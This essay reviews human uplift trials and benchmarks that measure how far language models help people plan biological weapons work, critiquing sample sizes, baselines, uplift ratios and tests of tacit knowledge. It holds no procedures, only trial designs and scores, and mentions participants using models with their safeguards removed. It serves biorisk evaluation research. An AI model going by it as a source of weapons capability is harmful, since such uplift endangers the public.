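In most proxy tests of uplift, people write plans and protocols or solve biology problems at a computer, and researchers score the results. RAND ran one of the earliest such trials. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes another, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the study of 57 novices. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* summarises RAND's trial and reports the largest of the six, Amazon's study of a model before its release.

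| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet, with or without a language model | Viability of a written plan | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Internet, with or without GPT-4 | Accuracy on five written tasks, out of 10 | Up 0.88 for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
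| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Internet, with or without Claude Opus 4 | Score for a written plan | 25% without the model, 63% with it |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Internet, with or without several models | Accuracy on eight sets of biology tasks | About 5% without the models, over 17% with them |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 biologists at doctoral level | Internet only, Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Mythos Preview | Critical errors in a written protocol, out of 18 | 6.6 with Opus 4.6, 4.3 with Mythos Preview |
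| Amazon, July 2026 | 527 non-experts across four kinds of weapon | Internet, with or without a pre-release model | Expert ratings of written plans | "Material uplift" for radiological weapons only |

The RAND and OpenAI studies tested models that are now long out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest, but their designs are still worth studying. RAND's p-value was 0.64, which means that if the language model had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed in about 64 of 100 such experiments. RAND therefore found no evidence of uplift, though with only 15 teams, the result is weak evidence that there was none.

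OpenAI had more participants but divided them into four groups of about 25, which it acknowledged could reveal only very large effects. It still read the small average gains as a sign that GPT-4 might improve experts' access to dangerous information, whereas RAND's researchers, as OpenAI describes them, had concluded that language models did not increase such access at the time. Neither trial had found a significant difference. OpenAI suggested that the conclusions might differ because its participants worked alone and for a much shorter time, and because its graders used another rubric. (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* says that OpenAI's evaluation had no control group and no randomisation, which is wrong on both counts.)

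The biologists seem to have gained more than the students, which would matter when comparing novice and expert uplift. But only the biologists had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. They may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their model did not refuse. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

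Walsh used these data to show how the triplets work. He treated each accuracy score as the probability of completing one step, simulated 10,000 attempts at a five-step plan, and assumed 100,000 deaths if all five steps succeeded. Expected deaths came to 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. These totals correspond to an average probability per step of about 0.35 without the chatbot and 0.44 with it, so multiplying small gains that were not statistically significant produced a 3.4-fold increase in expected deaths.

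Walsh calls the scenario theoretical and notes that making a plan is different from carrying it out. The more basic difficulty is that a score of 4 out of 10 does not mean a 40% chance of success, because someone with only part of the instructions may never succeed.

### A better plan that still fails

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 is the best-known example of this difficulty. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, whose users scored 42% on average. But every plan contained critical failures, so all the groups would have scored zero if only plans without such failures had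 counted.

A ratio of scores does not limit how much larger or smaller the ratio of successes can be. Suppose that average plan scores rise from 24 to 60 out of 100, which is 2.5 times better. If a plan has ten essential parts, the score is the share of parts a person gets right, and the parts are independent, the chance of getting all ten right rises from less than one in a million to about six in a thousand. This is an increase of more than 9,000 times, but the plan still nearly always fails. The same scores are also possible if nobody can get one of the ten parts right, in which case the chance of success is zero before and after.

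The ratio also depends on how the grader writes the rubric. If 20 of the 100 points are for things that everyone gets right, removing them changes scores of 24 and 60 into 4 and 40 out of 80, which raises the uplift from 2.5-fold to tenfold even though the participants' plans are the same. Two ratios are comparable only if a zero and a point mean much the same on both scales, and for scores from different rubrics they usually don't. This weakens part of Vaccaro and colleagues' case for the ratio, which is that it has no units and so permits comparison across different tasks.

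Anthropic decided before the trial that an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of at least 5, or a difference of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25%, so even if everyone with the model had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been 4 and the difference 0.75, both too low to reach the upper thresholds. Participants with the model could have exceeded the 2.8 threshold by averaging more than 70%, and they came close enough that Anthropic would not rule out a dangerous level of help.

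The groups were also small. Anthropic gives the averages as 25% and 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. If those are margins of error, the ratio between the averages could be as low as about 1.3 or as high as more than 6. When the control group scores low, a difference of a few points in its score changes the ratio a great deal.

A trial whose details are public is easy to criticize. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table covering seven AI developers, listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

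### Experts, with and without a control group

Anthropic's April 2026 trial came closer to counting successes. PhD-level biologists with no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. The rubric listed 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview did significantly better than the six who had only the internet, but none of them produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt still had two critical errors.

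Anthropic had said it would consider the result notable if users of the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical errors. If the errors were independent and equally likely, about 15% of protocols at that average would contain none. That makes 1.8 a sensible threshold for a warning, because a typical user would still fail but perhaps one in seven would have a protocol that might work on paper. Anthropic adds that there is a large gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

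These averages are rough. In an earlier round, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, one fewer than the ten who later used its successor, Opus 4.6. The newer model is unlikely to have made biologists worse. The groups were made up of different people, and the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later one had three days. If such differences can shift an average by a whole error, differences like these may also explain part of the 2.3-error gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

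Anthropic also ran the model five times with no human participant, and the resulting protocols averaged 4.0 critical errors, slightly fewer than those of the biologists who used it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every trial include a model-only condition, alongside people without AI and people with it. Without that condition, a researcher can't tell whether participants contributed to the result or only submitted the model's work. The difference matters for forecasting because a model that can do the whole written task alone helps anyone who can copy its output, whereas uplift from collaboration depends on the user's skill.

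Some exercises that companies call uplift trials have no control group, so they measure uplift only in the loose sense. In another test of Mythos Preview, ten biologists, all with access to the model, wrote scenarios for a catastrophe, and graders assessed how much the model had contributed. They judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

A team exercise in June 2026 compared experts on plant disease with general microbiologists when both had help from AI. Three biologists of each kind, each working with a specialist in language models, used Claude Mythos 5 to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease, a beneficial task that needs similar skills. Two of the three microbiologists' teams beat every team with a plant disease expert, which Anthropic called the strongest single sign that the model might substitute for scarce expertise. The teams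 took 16 hours to do work that graders thought would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams came out marginally ahead of the three generalist ones, although graders could not reliably tell which was which. With so few teams, neither order means much. There is also a gap in the design. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show that specialists would have beaten generalists without it. If they would not have, the model did not close a gap. Seven of nine participants told Anthropic that they could not have completed the task without the model, but they had never tried. (A small chemistry trial in June did include a control group, of three people against seven, and the people with the model did better.)

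### Which internet?

The "internet only" baseline is not fixed, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group to switch to a view without these answers. This gives a clean comparison between having and not having a language model, but it means the control group saw search results that most people no longer see. A trial would probably show less uplift from the same models if its control group searched in the ordinary way.

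Zhang and colleagues tested two sets of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without the models, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience mostly did a single computational task under one condition. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The paper's headline claim is that the models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and a ratio of odds is always further from 1 than the ratio of the chances. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly a 3.4-fold increase. That is still a large effect, larger than any OpenAI saw two years earlier, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

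Novices with the models also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets that allowed the comparison. The experts worked under different conditions, however, with 15 to 30 minutes per question. Even when they said they were completely certain, novices with the models averaged only about 45% accuracy, against about 35% for equally certain people in the control group. A confident error that loses one point on a test could delay a long project by months.

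The advantage disappeared in one of the eight task sets, where the researchers had given both groups the published paper that contained the key method. People without the models scored 0.58, against 0.53 for people with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper changed the task from finding the right source to understanding it. They also report that the instructions for this task accidentally left out a section, so the result should be read with some caution. If they are right, giving the control group a single document was enough to remove the advantage of access to several frontier models. Someone who already knows which paper to read would then get less uplift than someone who doesn't, and an average over both kinds of people would not match the uplift for either.

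Amazon's study used the same kind of baseline, people with a traditional search engine, but reached a much less alarming result for biology. Its 139 biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Some planned without the model, some used it from the start, and some planned without it and then revised their plan with it on another day. Each plan's scores were based on at least four ratings by experts who did not know which participants had used the model.

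*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* sets a demanding standard for "material uplift". On at least one measure, the model must improve both new and revised plans, and each improvement must be statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons and equal to at least a tenth of the scale. The biology result did not meet this standard, but the model may still have helped, because a real improvement in new plans alone would also have failed. The radiological result met the standard, and Amazon retrained the model and tested it again before wider release.

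The revision half of the design would tend to exaggerate uplift. People who revised their plans had the model and a second day, while the group that never used the model had only one day. Some of any improvement could therefore have come from the extra time to think. A group that revised without the model would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the extra time.

Amazon's result and Anthropic's 2.53 are not directly comparable, because the models, participants, rubrics and rules for declaring uplift all differed. Zhang and colleagues scored answers to defined problems, where a model that knows the answer can give it. Amazon's experts judged whole plans, in which a good answer at one stage may not correct an error at another.

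### Ten small releases

Baselines also move with time. Suppose that each new model makes people 20% more likely to succeed at a task than the previous model did. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor will report an uplift of 1.2 every time, even though the total uplift after ten releases is 1.2^10, or about 6.2. If 2% of people succeeded at the task at the start, more than 12% now do.

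Better trials would not solve this problem, because detecting a rise from 2% to 2.4% with reasonable reliability would take about 20,000 people in each group. Detecting the whole rise from 2% to 12.4% over ten releases would take only about 100 in each group. A developer could therefore run an honest trial of every release, find no significant difference in any of the ten, and still have increased the chance of success sixfold.

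The remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. The system cards for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview both say that Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. Small gains then add up in the published figure, as they should. But the conditions of 2023 get harder to recreate every year. Even if a control group in 2026 avoids AI, its members read websites that have changed since 2023, some of which now contain AI-written text, and they have habits formed by using chatbots.

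A moving baseline is also defensible, because releasing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available to everyone. But two companies can each point to the other's model and correctly calculate that their own release adds almost nothing, while the public is left with the combined effect of both. A government preparing for outbreaks needs to know the total change since a set point, which a fixed baseline measures, while a moving baseline helps a company decide whether to release a particular model. Readers will find an uplift figure hard to interpret unless they know which baseline it uses.

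In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is sensible if such a model is no more capable than one already tested in a trial. But drift would return if "doesn't push the frontier" came to include models that were each slightly better than the last, since their gains could add up without a new trial.

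Vaccaro and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative to running a human trial for every new model. Researchers would use past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, predict each new model's uplift from its scores, and run human trials only as spot checks or when a prediction crosses a preset threshold. Such predictions would be guesswork at present because there are only a handful of comparable trials to learn from. Benchmarks also stop being informative once models reach the highest scores. By the time of Opus 4, Anthropic already regarded one virology benchmark as saturated, since even an older Claude model had beaten the experts.

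### Should uplift be a core measure of safety?

Vaccaro and colleagues answer yes, because the usual tests leave out the user. Benchmarks score the model by itself, and human raters judge what it writes without trying to use it. Red-team exercises generally end when harmful content appears, which leaves open, as Casagrande had warned, whether that content would help anyone. Vaccaro and colleagues would ask whether a model meaningfully increases the harm that people can do, rather than whether it ever produces dangerous text. They note that companies have already promised to watch for something like this, but that each measures it in its own way, with samples that are too small and sometimes without a control group.

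Behavioural scientists normally worry most about reporting an effect that isn't there, but they advise the opposite priority in this field, where missing a real effect could do far more harm. They want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. They also want anyone who claims safety to show that the effect lies within agreed limits, since failing to find a significant difference does not show this. By that standard, neither RAND nor OpenAI showed that the early models were safe. Amazon's standard, by contrast, makes a real effect easier to miss, because it corrects for multiple comparisons and requires two kinds of uplift to agree.

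Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of an uplift that would matter. The number of participants needed to detect it depends almost entirely on the baseline, the share of people who succeed without the model. If the baseline is 15%, about a dozen people in each group would be enough to detect an increase to 75%. If it is 1%, detecting an increase to 5% would take nearly 500 in each group, more than any of the written trials has had. The dangerous tasks are presumably those at which hardly anyone succeeds unaided, so the trials that matter most need the most participants, which makes them the most expensive.

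When nobody succeeds without the model, the uplift ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would give such a result the highest scrutiny. This makes sense if the true baseline is zero. But if one person in 20 can do the task unaided, a control group of ten will contain no successes about 60% of the time, and a single success in the group with the model would then make the ratio infinite. With groups as small as Anthropic's, an infinite ratio may therefore be due to chance.

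*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024), which predates most of this evidence, argued that a claim about AI and biological risk needs a sound threat model and a robust way of testing it, and that existing research was weak on both. It found that the studies were early, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. In its assessment, the available literature suggested that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk.

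Later trials address part of the criticism about methods. Zhang and colleagues gave novices several models and many hours, and compared them with a control group, experts and the models alone. Amazon fixed its criteria before collecting data and recruited more than five times as many people as OpenAI had. Later results also count against the conclusion that models add little to what people can find out. By 2026, models were helping novices get several times as many biology problems right and helping biologists write better protocols. Transparency has improved less, since companies still test their own models and keep most rubrics secret, partly for good reasons.

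The criticism about threat models mostly still stands. All six trials assume that a better plan or answer brings a person closer to a weapon, and none of them tests this. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) concedes that text-based trials are imperfect proxies, because a real attempt also depends on tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. It argues that they still establish that a model could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* is sceptical but reaches a similar view. It says that the evaluations make the risk plausible without giving strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs, and that trials with physical tasks will probably be needed to answer people who regard physical work as the real obstacle.

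An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to enlarge its human-run evaluations, develop new ones with third parties and commission independent assessments of the risk. Larger trials would narrow the margins of error, and independent ones would reduce the worry that a company chooses the baseline that suits it best. But even a very large trial of written plans could not measure how many of the writers would get stuck in the laboratory.

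## Testing language models for tacit knowledge

AI developers publish scores on question sets that they describe as tests of tacit knowledge, and they use the scores to help judge how dangerous a model might be. Tacit knowledge is hard to test this way because a written question can test only what somebody has managed to write down.

Collins's division of tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and collective kinds partly explains how a written exam can test for it. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that the weak kind, which Collins also calls "relational", is tacit only because of circumstances that can change. "Which grease works best?" would have been a good exam question for the British physicists who hung sapphire from a greased thread, but no exam question could have replaced their year of practice.

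An exam of this kind therefore samples only the know-how that experts had noticed and could put into words, and misses what they do without noticing.

### The Gryphon questions

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a report on two models that anyone can download, describes a multiple-choice set named "Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting". OpenAI created it with Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had tested models for Anthropic in 2023. The questions focus on areas where a lack of tacit knowledge would hold people up. OpenAI intended the tacit knowledge questions to be "obscure to anyone not working in the field", so a person should have to know people in the field or track down a paper's authors to answer one. Only people who have tried the procedure should know the answers to the troubleshooting questions.

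Both definitions concern who knows something, regardless of whether it can be put into words. For example, the name of the only technician who can fix a laboratory's unreliable freezer would be obscure to outsiders, but it is explicit knowledge. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI lists tacit knowledge, protocols and accurate planning as types of sensitive information. In Collins's terms, the set covers weak tacit knowledge and some rare explicit knowledge.

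OpenAI compares the models with a consensus of experts, which scored 80%, and a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, who scored 63%. In August 2025, every model in the comparison scored above 63% and none scored above 80%, with OpenAI's o3 scoring highest. These models are now well behind the frontier, so their scores don't show how a current model would do.

The 17-point difference between the human scores might mean that the knowledge is spread across the field, with no single expert having all of it, but voting alone could also produce a difference of that size. If nine people are each right 63% of the time on questions with two options, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. Even if the knowledge is spread across experts, it isn't collective tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, because each expert could write down a share of it.

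The models' scores are hard to reconcile with the definitions, because a program that has never tried a procedure shouldn't be able to answer a question that only people who have tried it can answer. Someone may, for example, have written the answer down in a thesis or a forum post, or the model may have worked it out from general biology or eliminated the other options. OpenAI has never published the set, so a model can't have memorised the questions, but the facts behind the answers could still be in its training data. Higher scores therefore give less reason to think that the questions need hands-on experience.

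The set is still useful. Having to contact a paper's author for information is a real obstacle for someone who wants to avoid attention, and a model that supplies the information removes that obstacle. A high score is good evidence that a model can pass on what a field knows by word of mouth, though it does little to show that a reader could then do the work.

### Questions with pictures

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) is the benchmark on which o3 outscored 94% of virologists. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a test of practical virology knowledge rather than of the ability to complete a project from start to finish. Reflection AI counts 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. OpenAI used 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, which helped develop the test. People averaged 40% on them, and again every model did better.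 Because the reports use different numbers of questions, their percentages are not directly comparable.

A test that uses images comes closer to measuring somatic tacit knowledge than the Gryphon questions do. An experienced worker may recognise at a glance that a culture is unhealthy without being able to explain how. If a model can do the same from a photograph, it supplies some of that visual skill, so its user doesn't have to learn it, but it doesn't supply manual skill. The test also begins after somebody has decided what to photograph, and a beginner may not notice that anything looks odd.

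The images may matter less than their number suggests. The gpt-oss models accept only text, yet they were among those that beat the human average on questions that OpenAI calls multimodal. Perhaps they did very well on questions that didn't need an image, or perhaps the wording revealed more of the answer than the question writers intended. A total score therefore can't show how well a model reads images, which would require separate scores for questions with and without them.

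### Choosing an answer and producing one

In the same card, OpenAI reports two tests without answer options, and on these the models did worse than the experts.

One test is a modified version of ProtocolQA, a question set by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question is based on a common published protocol with a serious error added. It describes the result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI turned 108 of the multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience.

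The other, TroubleshootingBench, came out of a review in which outside experts made 22 recommendations about how OpenAI was testing the models. Scientists wrote out protocols they had personally used, and changed several steps if a protocol came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each of 52 protocols, 156 in all, by inserting a realistic mistake and describing how the experiment failed. Twelve other experts provided the human scores.

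| Test | Form of answer | Human scores | Models in August 2025 | Tacit knowledge within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | All above 63%, none above 80% | Weak |
| SecureBio's virology questions | Multiple choice, with images | 40% (average) | All above | Weak, and part of a trained eye |
| ProtocolQA, modified | Short answer | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | All below both | Weak |
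| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All below | Weak |

The models were ahead of most experts when they could choose from a list and behind when they had to produce the answer themselves. Unfamiliar material can't be the whole reason, because ProtocolQA uses common published procedures. A list that includes the correct answer supplies part of what a beginner lacks, and a real laboratory provides no such list. Experts also did worse without one. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63% on the multiple-choice Gryphon set and 36.4% on the open-ended TroubleshootingBench. The models scored above the first figure and below the second, so their scores fell further. The tests also used different questions and experts, so the format may not explain the whole change.

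OpenAI says that TroubleshootingBench focuses on "tacit, hands-on knowledge", and its method comes closer to testing this than the others do, because the protocols came from people's own work. Still, the text given to the model contains the mistake. A beginner who makes a mistake with their hands usually doesn't know it and would tell a chatbot that they had followed the instructions exactly, so the description would contain no error for the model to find. A good score could therefore overstate how much help a novice would get. It could also understate it, because a chatbot in a real conversation can ask what the person did, while the test allows only one short answer.

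### Skill in a multiple-choice test

Other developers use the term similarly. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, describes 300 multiple-choice questions, 100 of which have several correct answers. Some are meant to probe tacit knowledge, which the report explains as skills obtained through real-world execution. This definition describes how experts acquired their knowledge, but others may not have to acquire it the same way, and picking the right option doesn't prove that a person has the skill. Someone who has only read about swimming, for example, may know when a swimmer should breathe but be unable to swim.

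*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tested models on interpreting and changing real laboratory protocols, gives a more informative result. Its failure analysis found that models did comparatively well at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion, but worse when a task required tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would consider the most likely explanation or the best approach. The researchers drew this distinction from an informal reading of the failures and did not measure it, so it is only suggestive.

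If it holds up, it may be the closest a written test comes to collective tacit knowledge. When an answer key records what experts would consider best, the test measures whether a model shares a community's judgement, which the community may have no stated rule for reaching. A more mundane explanation is that questions of judgement are harder to mark fairly and that the key is sometimes wrong. Even a perfect match with the experts' answers wouldn't show that a model can do what a team does, because none of these tests involves people who have to divide up work, notice one another's mistakes and adjust.

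The International AI Safety Report 2026 states that models can provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge, citing o3's result against the virologists as its example. The qualification matters, and the claim is defensible if it refers to weak tacit knowledge. But the same passage explains tacit knowledge as practical expertise that people usually build only through laboratory work, so a reader could easily think the claim includes manual skill. Officials of the Biological Weapons Convention had earlier caused similar confusion by writing that online communities were transferring tacit knowledge.

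Olvera counts SecureBio's virology questions among the few efforts to test practical knowledge that goes far beyond textbooks, but leaves open whether they capture enough of it to predict what people could do. She also points out that forecasts based on tests of written knowledge would give no warning if AI tools began to acquire other kinds of knowledge.

### The case against the barrier

So far the argument has assumed that a lack of tacit knowledge does stop people. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, reject that assumption. They believe that assessments which rely on it create a false sense of security. Their argument has three premises:

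1. People without formal expertise have carried out complex technical work.
2. The elements that make such work succeed, such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, can go into words.
3. Language models can supply those words accurately.

They conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

To support their opening premise, Brent and McKelvey rely mainly on the case of a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 through difficult chemical work without formal training. To support their claim about words, they review past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses and derive a list of "elements of success" from these examples. To support their claim about models, they held dialogues with three models from 2024 about one demanding laboratory procedure, which they treat as a test case for others, and judged that the models guided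 the user accurately. An earlier version of the paper also criticizes existing benchmarks for overlooking the help that models give to people who are already skilled.

The argument is a useful response to people who offer "it takes tacit knowledge" as reassurance without explaining which steps need it, what kind they need, or how long a determined person would take to acquire it. If much of what people call tacit is only unwritten, a model that has read widely could supply a good deal of it, and the high multiple-choice scores fit this view fairly well. Some people who do such work also find the reassurance too strong. One reader of Olvera's essay, who had worked with DNA, called its account of tacit knowledge a slight exaggeration and thought most of the handling takes ordinary coordination and basic training.

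But a single success shows only that something is possible. Suppose 1,000 untrained people tried a difficult procedure from written instructions and one succeeded. The opening premise would be true, but the barrier would still have stopped the other 999. Researchers pick cases like the Norwegian one because the person succeeded, and people who give up leave few records. An estimate of risk like Righetti's depends far more on what share of people succeed than on whether anyone does.

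Lack of formal training is also different from lack of practice. A person who repeats a procedure until it works acquires tacit knowledge along the way, without a teacher and perhaps without noticing. So a self-taught success shows that one person could build up enough tacit knowledge alone, not that the work required none. The need for tacit knowledge then adds time and failed attempts but doesn't prevent success, much as Dennis concluded about nuclear weapons. A chatbot that shortened the process would then add to the danger even if it conveyed no skill directly.

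A success in chemistry is also weak evidence about living material. One reason, according to Olvera, is that a trace of contamination in a chemical is usually negligible, while a stray organism in a culture multiplies. Brent and McKelvey don't rely on chemistry alone, because the documented procedures they review are biological. But people mostly write up procedures for trained colleagues, and a document that is complete for those readers can be useless to a beginner.

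The dialogues have a similar limit. They test whether the text is accurate, and Brent and McKelvey had the knowledge to recognise an accurate answer. The argument also depends on a person without that knowledge being able to carry out the procedure the text describes. The dialogues don't test this, and the Norwegian case supports it only for one person in another field.

### Ouagrham-Gormley's reply

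Ouagrham-Gormley (2026) disputes that premise in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her article replies to the general view that AI removes the tacit knowledge barrier rather than to Brent and McKelvey by name, but three of her objections apply directly to their argument.

She argues that people without enough knowledge of the field can't tell whether a model's advice is right. The evidence so far supports her. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices who were completely certain of an answer they had reached with a model's help were right less than half the time. But being unable to recognise errors matters much less if models rarely make them, and models have been getting more accurate. Users also learn something from a failed experiment, although they may not learn which of thirty pieces of advice caused the failure.

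She also objects that even error-free instructions from a model would be explicit knowledge, and would not give the user laboratory skills or the expertise to adjust a procedure to local conditions. At the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, that adjustment took three more years even after the original team had come to help.

Text is explicit by definition, but it may still help someone become skilled. Nobody learns to drive just by listening, yet most people learn faster with an instructor in the car, even though the instructor mostly talks. A remark like "you're looking at the bonnet, look further ahead" is explicit, and it works because it comes at the right moment in the learner's own attempt. A chatbot could do some of this. It can pass on weak tacit knowledge directly, and it may shorten the practice that somatic knowledge requires. But unlike an instructor, who can see the road, a chatbot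 usually has only the information the learner thinks worth mentioning.

The same applies to local conditions. A protocol can't be tailored to each reader's equipment, but a person can describe their equipment to a chatbot and ask what to change. This only helps with differences somebody has noticed. It wouldn't have helped the Belgian researcher whose procedure stopped working at home if the cause was the water and nobody suspected it.

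Finally, Ouagrham-Gormley says that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that better tools can turn into text. She grants that such tips exist, and that scientists pass them on when they work together and talk. But she distinguishes several "reservoirs" of tacit knowledge that contain more than tips:

- Personal knowledge builds up over years of individual practice. Some of it is unconscious, and people may pass it on by working side by side without either of them noticing.
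- Communal knowledge belongs to a team, exceeds what its members know individually, and tends to disappear when they separate.
- Organisational knowledge lies in the habits of a workplace and in how it arranges the work.

In her view, all of these are necessary to repeat past work or adapt it to another purpose, and no individual can have them all. The list is useful for checking the benchmarks, which test only the part of personal knowledge that experts can express, but it overstates what every attempt needs. In her two main examples, Soviet facilities had to produce weapons designed at a Russian institute within the same programme. A person who wanted a cruder result wouldn't need to recreate a Soviet institute's habits. Someone working alone has no team to coordinate or share knowledge with, and it is unclear how much of a team's knowledge that person would have to replace.

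The two sides disagree less about skilled users. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that models may help experts diagnose problems, though she adds that experts would still have to check the advice in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey think that current tests miss, among other things, the help that models give skilled people. These claims are compatible, and both suggest that the dispute is mostly about novices.

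Brent and McKelvey disagree more sharply with Ouagrham-Gormley about what to do next. They want benchmarks that test whether a model can guide a user through each element of success, and think such benchmarks could also guide the training of safer models. Ouagrham-Gormley wants analysts to watch scientists who use AI in their experiments and record what goes wrong and how the scientists fix it. She suggests that the US National Academies or the National Institutes of Health could organise this, and would delay regulation until that evidence exists. Better benchmarks would strengthen the claim that models can give accurate written guidance, but that premise is already the least in doubt. Her proposal comes closer to testing the disputed step, which is turning that guidance into successful laboratory work. But scientists already have the skills in question, so researchers would have to watch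 novices to find out whether a novice needs them.

### Can a model have tacit knowledge of its own?

A model might itself have tacit knowledge, regardless of what a user can learn from it. Philosophers disagreed about whether machines could have such knowledge long before chatbots existed. According to Chuma and colleagues, Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that rules can't capture skills that depend on having a body, and Collins argued in 1990 that expert systems can't hold knowledge that exists in social practice.

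Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, although Davies denied that neural networks could. Davies defined tacit knowledge as internal structure that explains a pattern in behaviour. A child who adds "-ed" to an invented verb has it, because something in the child's mind produces the pattern even though the child can't state the rule. Budding adapts Davies's conditions to current models and cites preliminary evidence that some models meet them.

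If Budding is right, this is a discovery about how models work and has little bearing on weapons. A model could have any amount of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense and still give its user only text. The claim that models "have tacit knowledge" could therefore be true without showing what a novice could do in a laboratory.

Collins himself is sceptical. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, start from a 2014 study in which gravitational wave physicists explained why they ignored a paper from the fringe of their field. The physicists relied largely on tacit knowledge from conversations within a closed group of experts. Collins and Thorne argue that such conversations are typical of the early stages of knowledge, and that models can't, or at least don't, have access to them because they learn from written work. *Large language models eroding science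 understanding* (2026), by a group that includes them both, makes the related point that models' answers to a question on gravitational waves lacked the outlook that people acquire by working with the experiment.

Collins and Thorne also offer an explanation of why models improve. The Monty Hall problem is a famous puzzle about a game show with three doors. In 2023, ChatGPT failed a variant in which the famous answer no longer applies, but about a year later models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute this to people having written about the variant or corrected the models by hand in the meantime, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented a new variant, which a panel of people and a panel of models answered very differently, and predicted that models would soon catch up on that one too.

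The explanation fits weak tacit knowledge well. As people write down the tricks of a trade, models will learn them, and scores on the Gryphon questions should rise even if nothing else about the models changes. But as an account of reasoning, the explanation is too easy to confirm, because both a failure and a later success count as evidence for it. If models reliably solved new variants that nobody had ever discussed, that would be evidence against it, and researchers can test this by inventing some each year.

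They describe a tendency of language models that would matter in a laboratory. A model may give the settled answer that dominates the written record even when a small change in the question has made that answer nonsensical. Laboratory conditions often differ from the standard case in similarly small ways, so a model trained on many versions of a standard procedure might repeat the usual advice to a user whose equipment makes it wrong.

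### Learning from what experts do

A model may also be able to extract tacit knowledge that experts can't express. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on real online mathematics tutoring conversations in which a pupil makes a mistake, with replies from both a novice tutor and an expert teacher. In earlier research, interviews with four expert tutors had produced a three-step guide to responding to such mistakes. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to infer how the experts were thinking and write its own guide.

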